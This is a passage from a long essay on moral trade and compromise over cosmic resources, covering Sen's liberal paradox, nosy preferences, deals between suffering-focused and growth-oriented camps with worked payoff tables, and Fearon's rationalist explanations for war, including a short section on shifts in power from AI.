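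The proof doesn't depend on the book. Suppose one person has the final say between outcomes *a* and *b*, and another between *c* and *d*. The method of choosing has to work for any preferences people might have, so suppose the first person's order is *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* and the second's is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Their rights put *a* above *b* and *c* above *d*. Both prefer *b* to *c* and *d* to *a*, and if everyone else does too, the Pareto principle ranks those pairs the same way. The result is a cycle in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d*, and *d* beats *a*. If the two pairs share one outcome, as in Sen's story, the cycle has three steps. If the pairs are identical, the two people's rights conflict whenever they disagree.

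The circle would disappear if Lewd cared only about his own reading, since he would no longer want Prude to read the book instead of him.

Mapping Ignorance retells an example about marriage from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Alice would most like to marry Bob, and would rather marry Charlie than stay single. Bob would rather stay single, but he would marry Alice to stop her marrying Charlie. Charlie doesn't mind what happens. If Bob uses his right to stay single, Alice marries Charlie, although she and Bob would both prefer to marry each other.

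Dividing the cosmos gives each group the right to decide what happens in its own region. If two groups each care more about what happens in the other's region than in their own, both may regret using that right.

### Limits on the options, or rights to trade

Nozick thought that rights don't rank outcomes. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, by the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), explains that on Nozick's view people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining options. Once Lewd chooses to read the book and Prude chooses not to, society has nothing left to decide. According to Suzumura, Nozick's remark led other theorists to describe rights in terms of games in which each person has a set of permitted actions. Their approach removes the contradiction, but Prude and Lewd still end up with one outcome when both would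 prefer another.

Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Karni calls such rights alienable in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*. Prude could then agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to, a moral trade like Victoria and Paul's. The political theorists Brian Barry and Russell Hardin defended contracts like this as liberal. Barry argued that liberalism protects people's private choices from unwanted interference but doesn't stop them from trading those choices away.

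Sen answered that the contract would be hard to enforce. Suppose reading the book is worth 1 to Lewd and −1 to Prude, Lewd gains 2 if Prude reads it, and Prude loses 2 if Lewd reads it. Without a contract, Lewd reads it and scores 1, and Prude scores −2. If both keep the contract, Prude reads it and Lewd doesn't, so Lewd scores 2 and Prude −1. But Prude can raise his score to 0 by only pretending to read, and Lewd can raise his to 3 by secretly reading the book.

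A commenter on the Crooked Timber blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) objected to what enforcement would involve. If Lewd picked up the book a week later, the state would have to fine him, and imprison him if he refused to pay. The commenter thought that no liberalism worth the name would enforce every contract people freely make, and gave selling oneself into slavery as another example of a contract it would not enforce.

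Sen also complained that Gibbard's solution sacrifices personal rights whenever they conflict with the Pareto principle. Chang replies that people give up a right only when they care more about what they get in return, so forbidding the trade would overrule their priorities.

Sen's last objection was that Prude and Lewd might not want the contract if they thought people should mind their own business. Chang thinks this removes the conflict, because if either man prefers, all things considered, not to trade, then they don't both prefer the trade. Sen says both could still be happier with the deal they refuse, since what people choose can differ from what would make them happier. That is true, but it is hard to see why society should insist on a benefit that people have turned down. By 1992 Sen agreed that people should generally be free to trade such rights, though he still doubted that a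 good liberal would want to.

His point about minding one's own business matters for larger groups. If even one party respects the others' rights enough to prefer that they exercise them, and wants that preference to count, a deal to override those rights no longer has everyone's support.

### Dividing or gambling

Suppose two groups can either split cosmic resources equally or take a 50/50 gamble in which the winner gets everything. Both have satiable values, and half of the resources is enough to satisfy either group completely. Each group assigns a value of 1 to being fully satisfied and 0 to having nothing. Each also dislikes the other's practices, and would lose *n* if the other group practised them everywhere.

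If the loss grows in proportion to how much the other group practises, an equal split costs each group half of *n*:

division = 1 − *n*/2
gamble = ½ × 1 + ½ × (0 − *n*) = ½ − *n*/2

Division is better by exactly ½, however large *n* is. Each group can expect the same amount of what it hates with or without division, because the other group practises either in half of the cosmos for certain or in all of it with a 50% chance. People who want to minimise total suffering have preferences like this.

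But some people want a practice not to exist at all, so that a single instance anywhere costs them the full *n*:

division = 1 − *n*
gamble = ½ × 1 + ½ × (0 − *n*) = ½ × (1 − *n*)

The gamble is now worth half as much as the division, so division is better if *n* is less than 1. If *n* is greater than 1, both values are negative, and the gamble is better because its loss is half as large.

| *n* | Gamble | Division, if the loss grows with the amount | Division, if any instance costs *n* |
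|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The proportional case assumes that the group that won the gamble would carry out its practice everywhere. If that group were satisfied with half of the resources and stopped there, the losing group would face no more of the practice than it would under division, and division would be better only if *n* were below 2.

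Division is harder when the groups have unequal odds of winning a war. If any instance of the practice causes a loss of *n*, a group with a 90% chance of winning accepts an equal division only if *n* is below about 0.11. A larger share doesn't help, because the practice would still exist somewhere. If the loss is instead proportional to how much of the cosmos has the practice, the group accepts half only if *n* is below 0.25. It would always prefer a 90% share to a war, though, because that share confines the practice to a tenth of the cosmos.

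### Paying for a ban

When one group objects to a practice existing at all, the groups may still be able to agree to ban it everywhere. Suppose that reformers lose 1.5 if traditionalists follow a certain custom anywhere, while the traditionalists don't mind how the reformers live. The reformers would rather gamble than divide the future, since gambling gives them −0.25 and dividing gives them −0.5.

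Without the custom, the traditionalists enjoy their territory less and score only 0.8 times their share of the resources. Half of the resources would give them 0.4, less than the 0.5 they expect from the gamble, so they would refuse a ban on those terms. They would accept one in return for three-quarters of the resources, which would give them 0.6. The remaining quarter would give the reformers 0.5 if their score rises steadily until they have half of the resources.

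| Outcome | Reformers | Traditionalists |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division, custom allowed | −0.5 | 1 |
| Even gamble | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Equal division, custom banned | 1 | 0.4 |
| Custom banned, traditionalists get three-quarters | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Only the last arrangement is better for both groups than the gamble. The reformers would even give up their entire share to get the ban, since 0 is better than −0.25. But if the custom were the only thing the traditionalists valued, they would score 0 without it, and no amount of resources would persuade them to stop.

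When each group loses 1.5 from the other's customs, a deal has to ban both customs. If only one were banned, the group that gave it up would still lose 1.5 from the other's, leaving it at −0.5 even if it were otherwise fully satisfied. If both are banned and each group then scores 0.4 from half of the resources, both do better than by gambling, which gives each an expected score of −0.25. By the same arithmetic, two rival religions that cared only about worship would rather agree that nobody should worship, which gives each 0, than gamble. Real believers would probably refuse, which suggests that some of them don't treat worship as something to add and subtract.

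### Distance, ignorance and reflection

A practice may bother people less if it happens far away. This seems likely for someone like Prude, who suffers from the thought of another person's pleasure and might think of it less often if that person lived in another galaxy. But it is less likely for people who care about victims, since distance doesn't make the victims' pain any less bad.

Wealth may also make people care about more distant events, and people who own galaxies would be far richer than anyone today. Pelc points out that many trade agreements include standards on labour, gender or human rights. He thinks some of these standards reflect real moral concern, though some economists call them a cynical way to protect domestic industries from poorer competitors. He also thinks a country's concern may spread beyond its borders as it gets richer.

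*Stratified Utopia* proposes "firewalls" to keep people in its inner layers, who would live ordinary lives, from learning about the stranger layers farther out. The author thinks that knowing about those layers could make everyday concerns feel trivial, and that beings there might offer trades or arguments that changed people's values.

A firewall would spare people distress about a practice they oppose, but it wouldn't fulfil a wish that the practice not happen. Whoever negotiated the division would also have to know what lay beyond the firewall. The author sees a further injustice, because people in the inner layers would have worse lives by most measures and wouldn't know that better ones were available. The author proposes moving them outward when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection. A firewall would also rule out teaching people about other communities, as happens in Alexander's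 Archipelago.

Reflection could remove nosy preferences that depend on mistakes. Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, revealed by their behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Someone who objects to a distant sect because of a false rumour about it would drop the objection on learning the truth.

People may not want to reflect that far, though. Forethought compares them to politicians, who choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. A religious group might consult a superintelligence only if it never questioned the faith. Even good arguments may not persuade people quickly, and Forethought compares the difficulty to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Reflection could also make people nosier, since someone who became convinced that all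 suffering matters equally would start to care about galaxies they had ignored.

### Whether nosy preferences should count

If nosy preferences persist, a settlement could ignore them. Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences about what others should get. A white applicant to a segregated law school may support segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought utilitarians should count only personal preferences.

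Williams argued that if a majority finds the mere presence of a minority disagreeable, a utilitarian who counts all preferences might have to approve of removing the minority. Hare replied that no actual Nazis wanted this intensely enough to outweigh the suffering of their victims. Chang answers that the desire doesn't have to be intense if enough people share it. If removing the minority benefits each bigot by 1 unit and harms each victim by 10,000, the total benefit exceeds the total harm once there are more than 10,000 bigots for every victim. In a civilisation of trillions, a small sect could easily be outnumbered by more than that.

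Dworkin argued that including external preferences counts some people twice, because a person's chances then depend partly on how much others like them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring these preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang thinks the charge of double counting assumes what Dworkin needed to prove. Dworkin later said he had meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument.

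Dworkin also argued that a Nazi's preference contradicts the utilitarian premise that everyone's preferences matter equally. Chang finds this argument too broad, since it would also exclude preferences based on Rawls's theory of justice. Harsanyi at first wanted to exclude only hostile preferences, such as sadism and envy. He argued that general goodwill toward others can never oblige anyone to help a person hurt someone else out of malice. He later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should also exclude preferences for helping particular people.

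Ignoring external preferences would give no weight to the sect's wish that strangers worship its god, or to the ecologist's wish to protect distant wilderness, though the interests of any animals living there would still count. The person who opposes suffering would lose much less, because the victims' personal preference not to suffer would remain.

Chang suggests a compromise in which external preferences count when satisfying them benefits everyone, but may not count when people's preferences conflict. The reformers' deal seems to pass this test, since both groups prefer it to the gamble. But if the reformers had no right to force a gamble, the traditionalists' alternative to the deal would be an equal division with their custom intact, which they score at 1. Without the custom they would score at most 0.8, even if they owned everything. The traditionalists agree to the ban only because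 the reformers would otherwise fight.

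## Compromise between reducing suffering and expanding life

People who want to prevent suffering everywhere are in conflict with people who want to fill space with life. Writers on both sides have proposed terms for a compromise.

### Expansion as a triumph

On growth-oriented views, each additional happy life makes the world better, so leaving the galaxies empty would be an enormous waste. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, cites estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of human life, or 10⁶⁰ if computers could run human minds. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Bostrom thinks people should above all maximise the chance of an "okay outcome", which requires avoiding events that would wipe humanity out or cause great suffering. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, calls settling space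 humanity's best chance of long-term survival.

Growth-oriented people also care about lives that never begin. Forethought points out that if the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian may see the absence of those additional people as a huge loss, even though no one feels it.

People who want to expand life can still take suffering very seriously. In a comment on Knutsson and Vinding's introduction to suffering-focused ethics, a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, agreed that torture is far worse than ordinary pleasure is good. But the commenter thought that most people behind a veil of ignorance would choose great joy with some bad days over a life that was never very bad or very good. The philosopher Thomas Hurka objects to counting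 only suffering because it implies that creating nothing is better than creating billions of ecstatic people if one of them would have a brief toothache.

### Expansion as a danger

People with suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Some give moral weight only to suffering, while others also give some weight to happiness or accept duties such as respecting people's autonomy.

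Knutsson and Vinding argue that extreme suffering always has a victim, whereas nobody suffers from the absence of a pleasure that never existed. People call a famine an emergency, but they don't call it an emergency when nobody makes contented people ecstatic. Someone in agony may judge that nothing could make up for it, and Knutsson and Vinding don't see how other people's happiness could override that judgement. They see empty space as peaceful and in no need of improvement. They reply to Hurka that their main concern is severe suffering, and that nobody can create a world of billions of people where the only suffering is a toothache. Real attempts to create huge happy populations would risk producing terrible lives.

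Vinding imagines a population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999% are extremely happy. The remaining 10²⁴ live in extreme suffering, which is more than 100 trillion sufferers for every person alive today. A growth-oriented person could give each life of extreme suffering as much weight as a million happy ones and still find 100 times more good than bad.

The actual future might be much worse than this example. Vinding cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres, who expect space settlement to lead to continual war. Torres would choose whichever option has the least bad worst case, and therefore opposes settling space. But according to *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019), most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive. They concentrate on the worst outcomes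 because of strong moral assumptions, or because few other people work on the problem.

### Expansion with safeguards

Tomasik has serious reservations about settling space, but he is willing to let others do it because they care about it so much. In return, he hopes they will maintain safeguards against suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), also by Tomasik, proposes that suffering reducers accept expansion and that people who want expansion concentrate on making it humane and well governed instead of more likely.

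In Tomasik's small-scale example of a safeguard, a company trains robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer, and protesters demand a ban. Under the compromise, the company may use the method only when it shows an ethics committee a clear need. On a larger scale, he compares suffering inside computer programs to pollution. People who object could persuade others to run slightly less efficient programs that don't suffer, in exchange for stars the objectors might otherwise have controlled. They would have plenty of stars to offer, because people who only want to reduce suffering need little more than enough computing power to work out how.

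Some invented scores show when both sides would accept.

| Outcome | Growth-oriented side | Suffering-focused side |
|---|---|---|
| Free expansion | 100 | −100 |
| Expansion with safeguards | 98 | −10 |
| No expansion | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that without a deal the suffering-focused side has a chance *q* of blocking expansion, for example by winning support for a treaty. The growth-oriented side then expects 100 × (1 − *q*). If *q* is above 2%, this is less than the 98 it gets from safeguarded expansion. The suffering-focused side expects −100 × (1 − *q*). If *q* is below 90%, this is worse than the −10 it gets from safeguarded expansion. Safeguarded expansion is therefore better for both sides when *q* is between 2% and 90%. At 50%, the growth-oriented side gains 48 points and the suffering-focused side gains 40.

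Smaller deals can still benefit both sides outside that range if their scores are proportional to the number of galaxies affected. With a 1% chance of blocking, the two sides expect scores of 99 and −99 without a deal, and putting safeguards in a quarter of the galaxies would raise these to 99.5 and −77.5. With a 95% chance, they expect 5 and −5, and expanding with safeguards into a quarter of the galaxies while leaving the rest empty would raise these to 24.5 and −2.5.

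The same arithmetic applies if each side already owns a share of space. Suppose the suffering-focused side owns a tenth of the galaxies. If it left them empty while the other side expanded freely, the expanding side would score 90 and the suffering-focused side −90. If it traded its galaxies for safeguards everywhere, the scores would be 98 and −10.

These deals are possible because the safeguards remove 90% of what one side fears and only 2% of what the other wants. If the first percentage were smaller than the second, no chance of blocking would make the full deal attractive to both sides.

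### When no happiness can offset suffering

Some suffering-focused people think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. That view alone doesn't prevent a deal, since the score of −10 gives no credit for happiness. They would never call safeguarded expansion good, but they could still prefer it to a 50% chance of free expansion. People with milder views might welcome safeguarded expansion. Kovic, for example, argues from a weakly negative utilitarian view, which gives suffering extra weight but also counts happiness. He thinks the risks of settling space could outweigh all its benefits, and concludes that people have a duty to reduce those risks.

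A deal is harder to reach with someone who thinks that any future containing extreme suffering is equally unacceptable. That person would score safeguarded expansion at −100 unless the safeguards were perfect, and in a population of 10³² even a failure rate of one in 100 million would be a catastrophe.

Others may reject the compromise on principle. The philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson argued in 1979 that it is wrong to benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if that means someone else suffers unbearably. Someone who treated this rule as a side constraint might be unable to accept the compromise.

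### Which minds can suffer

The two sides also have to agree on whom the safeguards protect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) notes that digital minds might be able to suffer according to some theories of consciousness, though philosophers dispute this. Vinding argues that even a small chance that a being can suffer matters when there are many such beings. If there are 2,000 insects for every fish and each insect has a 1% chance of being able to suffer as intensely as a fish, the expected number of insects able to suffer that intensely is 20 per fish.

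Suppose the suffering-focused side thinks that 80% of the suffering in a free expansion would occur in minds that the other side regards as unfeeling machines. Safeguards again prevent 90% of the suffering in the minds they cover. If they also cover the disputed minds, the growth-oriented side loses 15 points instead of 2, because more programs need replacing.

| Minds covered | Growth-oriented side | Suffering-focused side | Chance of blocking at which both accept |
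|---|---|---|---|
| Only those both sides think can suffer | 98 | −82 | 2% to 18% |
| All that either side thinks can suffer | 85 | −10 | 15% to 90% |

A weak suffering-focused side would have to settle for the narrow version. Tomasik hopes that factual disagreements will shrink, because a rational person treats other people's beliefs as evidence. That may help with questions that experiments can answer, but it is not clear that any experiment could show whether a program feels pain. The parties could agree to extend protection to new kinds of mind if the evidence changed, but would need to decide who judges that evidence.

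### Safeguards that erode

Once space colonization begins, the growth-oriented side has what it wants, while the suffering-focused side has given up its chance to block expansion and still depends on the safeguards lasting. The growth-oriented side would also do slightly better by its own values if the safeguards lapsed, so it has little selfish reason to repair them.

Suppose the safeguards have a 1% chance of failing permanently every thousand years. Over 100,000 years, the chance of failure is 63%. If failure makes the whole future as bad as free expansion, the suffering-focused side's expected score is −10 − 90 × 0.63, or about −67. It should accept the deal only if its chance of blocking expansion is below 33%. Tomasik doubts that anyone can build AI systems whose goals stay fixed for billions of years, and inspecting distant galaxies would be even harder. The suffering-focused side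 would therefore do better to insist on seeing safeguards work near Earth before agreeing to wider expansion.

### Getting only what is cheap

Suffering reducers would be partly right to complain that the deal gives them only what the stronger side can easily give up. Stricter safeguards might cut their loss from 10 points to 1, but the growth-oriented side would lose 20 points and would agree only if the suffering reducers had more than a 20% chance of blocking expansion. A weaker group would have to accept the milder safeguards. With these scores that isn't much of a hardship, because the milder safeguards remove most of the suffering, but the deal would be a poor one if they removed only a tenth of it.

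Concessions that require little sacrifice also raise the baseline problem Ord described, because the other side might have made them anyway. If the growth-oriented side were certain to adopt safeguards without a deal, the suffering-focused side would give up its chance of blocking expansion and get nothing in return. If the probability of safeguards without a deal were 60%, the deal would still benefit the suffering-focused side as long as its chance of blocking expansion were below 78%.

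Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, thinks most people would support preventing intense suffering if they had to give up almost nothing. But the way people treat animals is a reason not to rely on this. Forethought notes that people kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise or speak up for themselves. Digital minds might be just as powerless, so an explicit promise to prevent suffering could be worth having even from people who say they care.

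### Why suffering reducers might cooperate

Besides the usual gains from compromise, Vinding gives reasons to cooperate that are specific to reducing suffering. Hatred and revenge may be among the main causes of the worst outcomes, and a movement that antagonises others could provoke people to harm the beings it wants to protect. Rivals might also exploit its concern for those beings by threatening to harm them.

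In *Common ground for longtermists*, Tobias Baumann (2020), a researcher on s-risks, lists aims that both sides share, including avoiding major wars, preventing a permanent dictatorship, widening moral concern to all sentient beings and developing powerful technologies carefully. The two sides disagree about whether preventing human extinction is good in itself. But Baumann points out that even someone who cares only about suffering might want humanity to survive if aliens with worse values would otherwise settle the same space. If the aliens' expansion would score −50 for the suffering-focused side, then even certain success in blocking humanity would be worse for that side than the safeguards deal, which scores −10.

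Ajantaival (2021) argues in *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics* that people who give moral weight only to suffering still have reason to value many other things, because those things help reduce it.

Vinding also describes the dangers of cooperating. Observers may think someone who trades moral concessions has sold out, and trust that person less. People can become too accommodating because they fear confrontation, and some opponents are too aggressive to be good partners. He doubts that a small movement can make the whole world much more cooperative, so he would start with relations inside the movement and with its neighbours.

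Tomasik advises suffering reducers to cooperate first and stop if the other side takes advantage. As a warning, he cites Barack Obama, who he thinks repeatedly made concessions to Republicans and got nothing back. This advice suits political bargaining before expansion, when the two sides will deal with each other many times, but it offers little protection once expansion begins and suffering reducers have nothing left to withhold.

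### A small trade in 2019

The two camps have already made one exchange, over how to write about the future. Both belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which prioritized reducing future suffering, asked its allies to avoid writing anything that might lead readers to consider causing human extinction. It also asked them to present the best arguments against their own views and to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. Vollmer and colleagues thought these rules would help their own cause too, since attempts to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire. They expected cooperation to bring joint research retreats, better access to large donors and advice from senior researchers.

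In response, Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asked growth-oriented writers to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a tragic future, to say when their claims assume that future lives will be good on average, and, if they felt comfortable, to discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms. Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and several organisations endorsed the document. Beckstead was also an investigator for a $1 million grant to the foundation from Open Philanthropy, which called itself ambivalent about the foundation's work.

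The suffering-focused side seems to have conceded more, since its writers had to present the case against their own view. Both sets of guidelines required writers to put honesty before cooperation if the two conflicted. The exchange required little sacrifice and covered only what people wrote, so it is weak evidence of what either side would give up in a compromise over galaxies.

Growth-oriented writers have since suggested larger concessions. Forethought suggests setting aside resources for satiable values, and thinks preventing threats is worth a considerable sacrifice, partly because many moral views weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones. Optimists about the future may still give safeguards low priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide acknowledges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which makes reducing them less valuable to people who expect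 the future to be very good.

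## Why rational agents might still fight

Growth-oriented and suffering-focused people could both prefer expansion with safeguards to a struggle over whether to settle space, and still end up in the struggle. Wars between countries raise the same puzzle. Both sides lose lives and property, so both would have done better to sign the eventual peace terms before the fighting started. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who understand this still fail to agree. The fact that each side expected to gain, or that nobody could stop them, doesn't explain why they didn't make a deal instead.

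Suppose incumbents and newcomers dispute resources worth 1, and neither group minds risk. The incumbents have a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 0.1. The incumbents can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and the newcomers 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives the incumbents between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. In general, if the incumbents' chance of winning is *p* and the incumbents' and newcomers' costs are *c*₁ and *c*₂, both sides do better with any split that gives the incumbents between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂.

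The range of divisions that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their two costs of war added together, and Fearon measures those costs relative to the value of the prize. To a group that wanted as many galaxies as possible, even a war that ruined Earth might count as a cost of only 0.001. If one of two such groups had a 0.6 chance of winning, they would have to agree on a split that gave it between 0.599 and 0.601 of the prize. Risk aversion widens the range, while increasing returns can leave no division that both sides prefer to war.

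Economists would expect the parties to find a deal anyway, because the Coase theorem holds that rational people who negotiate freely will reach the outcome with the largest total benefit. But Baliga and Sjöström (2013) point out in *Bargaining and War* that the theorem assumes, among other things, that everyone has complete information and can freely pay everyone else.

### Secrets and bluffs

If the incumbents and the newcomers were each certain of winning, each would expect 0.9 from war, and no split gives both sides 0.9. Fearon argues that perfectly rational agents with the same information would agree on the odds, so they can disagree like this only if at least one side knows something the other doesn't, such as a war plan or the true quality of its army. The two sides could resolve the disagreement by telling each other what they know, but each also wants good terms, and a side that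 seems stronger or more willing to fight gets better ones.

Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, give the example of a country that is equally likely to be strong, with a 75% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 25% chance. Its rival can't tell which. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting. If the country is strong, it will fight unless it gets at least 0.65, so only an offer that large is certain to prevent war. But a weak country would pretend to be strong and take the 0.65 too, leaving the rival with 0.35. The rival does better by offering 0.15, which a weak country accepts and a strong one refuses. The rival then expects 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5, and the chance of war is 50%.

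Fearon proves for a similar model that announcements with no direct effect on either side's payoffs don't change the risk of war, because everyone would announce whatever got them the best treatment. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Leaders can make themselves more credible by doing something a bluffer would be afraid to do, such as mobilising troops, but this can itself lead to war.

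The problem disappears if a strong country can easily prove its strength. Any country that offers no proof then looks weak, so all but the weakest have a reason to provide it. But sometimes the proof would destroy the advantage. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses, but the Russians would not have believed Japan's claims, and explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan.

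Better reasoning might prevent many wars that people blame on secrets, even if the secrets remained. Rational leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances when an opponent refuses to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so. He concluded that trouble with analysing a complex world may have caused more disagreements about strength than private information did.

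### Deals that the stronger side can reopen

Two sides that know everything about each other may still be unable to trust each other's promises. Suppose everyone can see that the newcomers are growing stronger, and that the incumbents' chance of winning a war will soon fall from 60% to 30%. Each side would lose 0.1 of the total at stake by fighting. If the parties can reopen the deal after the shift, the incumbents will get at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, because the newcomers would rather fight than concede more. The incumbents can get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fighting now, so they attack.

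The newcomers would promise the other side half of everything forever, since war today is worth only 0.3 to the newcomers. But once the odds have changed, war will be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to them, which is more than the half they would keep, so they will have a reason to break the promise.

The newcomers could try to compensate the incumbents in advance by letting them have everything until the shift. If a fraction *w* of the total value arrives before then, the incumbents get at best *w* + 0.4 × (1 − *w*), which is more than 0.5 only if *w* is above one-sixth. In a quarrel over a province, a few decades might be enough. When the resources will last for billions of years, the period before the shift holds almost none of the total value, so the newcomers would have to hand over something they could never take back.

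Better reasoning doesn't help here, because neither side has made a mistake. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself.

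Advanced AI could shift power much faster than Russian railways and conscripts did. Suppose two countries would have even odds in a war today, but one will soon gain a lead in AI that cuts its rival's chance of winning to 5%. If war costs each country 0.1, the rival can get 0.4 by fighting now and at most 0.15 by waiting. Rendall and colleagues fear this kind of attack in an AI race. Nuclear weapons reduce the temptation to attack. If war would cost each country 0.4, the rival would get only 0.1 by fighting now, so it would attack only if it expected to get even less by waiting.

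A rising country can protect itself by giving away some of its new strength. In the European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. Leading AI countries could similarly share their models and chips, or slow down together as the United States and China do in *AI 2040*.

Concessions can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. The Winter War followed. In the solar system, a group that kept the peace by giving a rival more of the Sun's energy might be helping the rival to attack later. Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the odds of winning. Otherwise, small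 concessions over a long time may give the stronger side a reason to keep waiting.

Peace can also fail when whoever attacks first gains a large advantage. Suppose the incumbents would have a 75% chance of winning if they attacked first but only 50% if the newcomers did. The incumbents would then attack unless they got a share of at least 0.65, and the newcomers would attack if the incumbents got more than 0.6, so no split would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself, since the countries that fought in 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for some time. He thinks it is more likely to make other disputes harder to settle.

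Jackson and Morelli think commitment problems are probably the most common reason bargaining fails, and they expect these problems to cause longer wars than secrets about strength do. Fighting reveals who is stronger, so a war that began because of such secrets can end quickly. If the war began because the sides couldn't trust each other's promises, it may continue until one side wins or neither can keep fighting.

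### Prizes that nobody can split

Fearon's remaining cause of war is a prize that can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne, which was the subject of a dispute between France and Prussia before they went to war in 1870. He finds this cause the least convincing because most disputes involve several issues, and one side can usually compensate the other with money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France. People can also take turns or draw lots, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

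Powell (2006) argues that fighting over an indivisible prize is a kind of commitment problem. Even two religions that both insist on having the whole Temple Mount could hold a lottery with the same odds of winning as a war and avoid the destruction. They would fight only if they expected the loser of the lottery to ignore the result.

### Leaders and coalitions

Fearon treats each side as a single rational agent. Jackson and Morelli add two causes that arise when a side has many members or when there are more than two sides.

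Leaders may start a war that their people would reject, because the leaders expect glory or wealth and don't face the same dangers. Citizens sometimes have a reason to choose such a leader anyway, since an opponent will offer better terms to a negotiator who seems eager to fight. More intelligent leaders would pursue their own interests more effectively, which might make this problem worse.

When there are three or more sides, any agreement may be unstable. Suppose three equally strong groups each own a third of the galaxies, and any two can easily defeat the other. Two can attack the third and end up with nearly half each. Any other division has the same weakness, because some group must hold at least a third and the others can gain by attacking it. Jackson and Morelli point out that war remains possible even with complete information and binding agreements, as long as two groups can still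 abandon the talks and join forces.

They also describe how fear of an irrational rival can lead two rational countries to war. A careful country will buy some weapons if there is a small chance that its rival is irrational. The rival may see the weapons and buy more of its own, in case the careful country is the irrational one. This can continue until both are ready to strike first.

### What carried-out threats could cancel

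Threats can also do harm that has nothing to do with the resources in dispute. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that carrying out even a few threats could cancel much of what trade achieves. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and the other 99% to create things of value. If the harm from a unit of resources counts *k* times as much as the good a unit can do, the total value is 0.99 − 0.01*k*. The future is worth 0.98 if *k* is 1, nothing if *k* is 99, and about −9 if *k* is 1,000. *k* could be high because of a suffering-focused moral view, or because some terrible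 things take fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them.

Satiable moral views put a ceiling on value. The effect of threats on such a view depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the good minus the bad, a huge surplus of good can still bring the future close to the ceiling. If good and bad are capped separately, more good can't compensate for the harm once good reaches its limit. For example, if good things can add at most 1 and bad things can subtract at most 1, a large enough civilisation may reach both limits and score zero.

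| How a moral view counts value | Chance of a mostly great future if people carry out a small but meaningful number of threats |
|---|---|
| Ceiling, bad subtracted from good first, bad not weighted heavily | Likely |
| Ceiling, bad subtracted from good first, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely |
| Ceiling, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely |
| No ceiling, bad not weighted heavily | Uncertain |
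| No ceiling, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely |

If nobody carried out threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill would be optimistic about all the views with a ceiling. Views without one would still gain little from trading with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They also say they haven't studied threats closely. Few people write about the subject in public, partly because learning about threats may make people more likely to use them.

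### Commitments that collide

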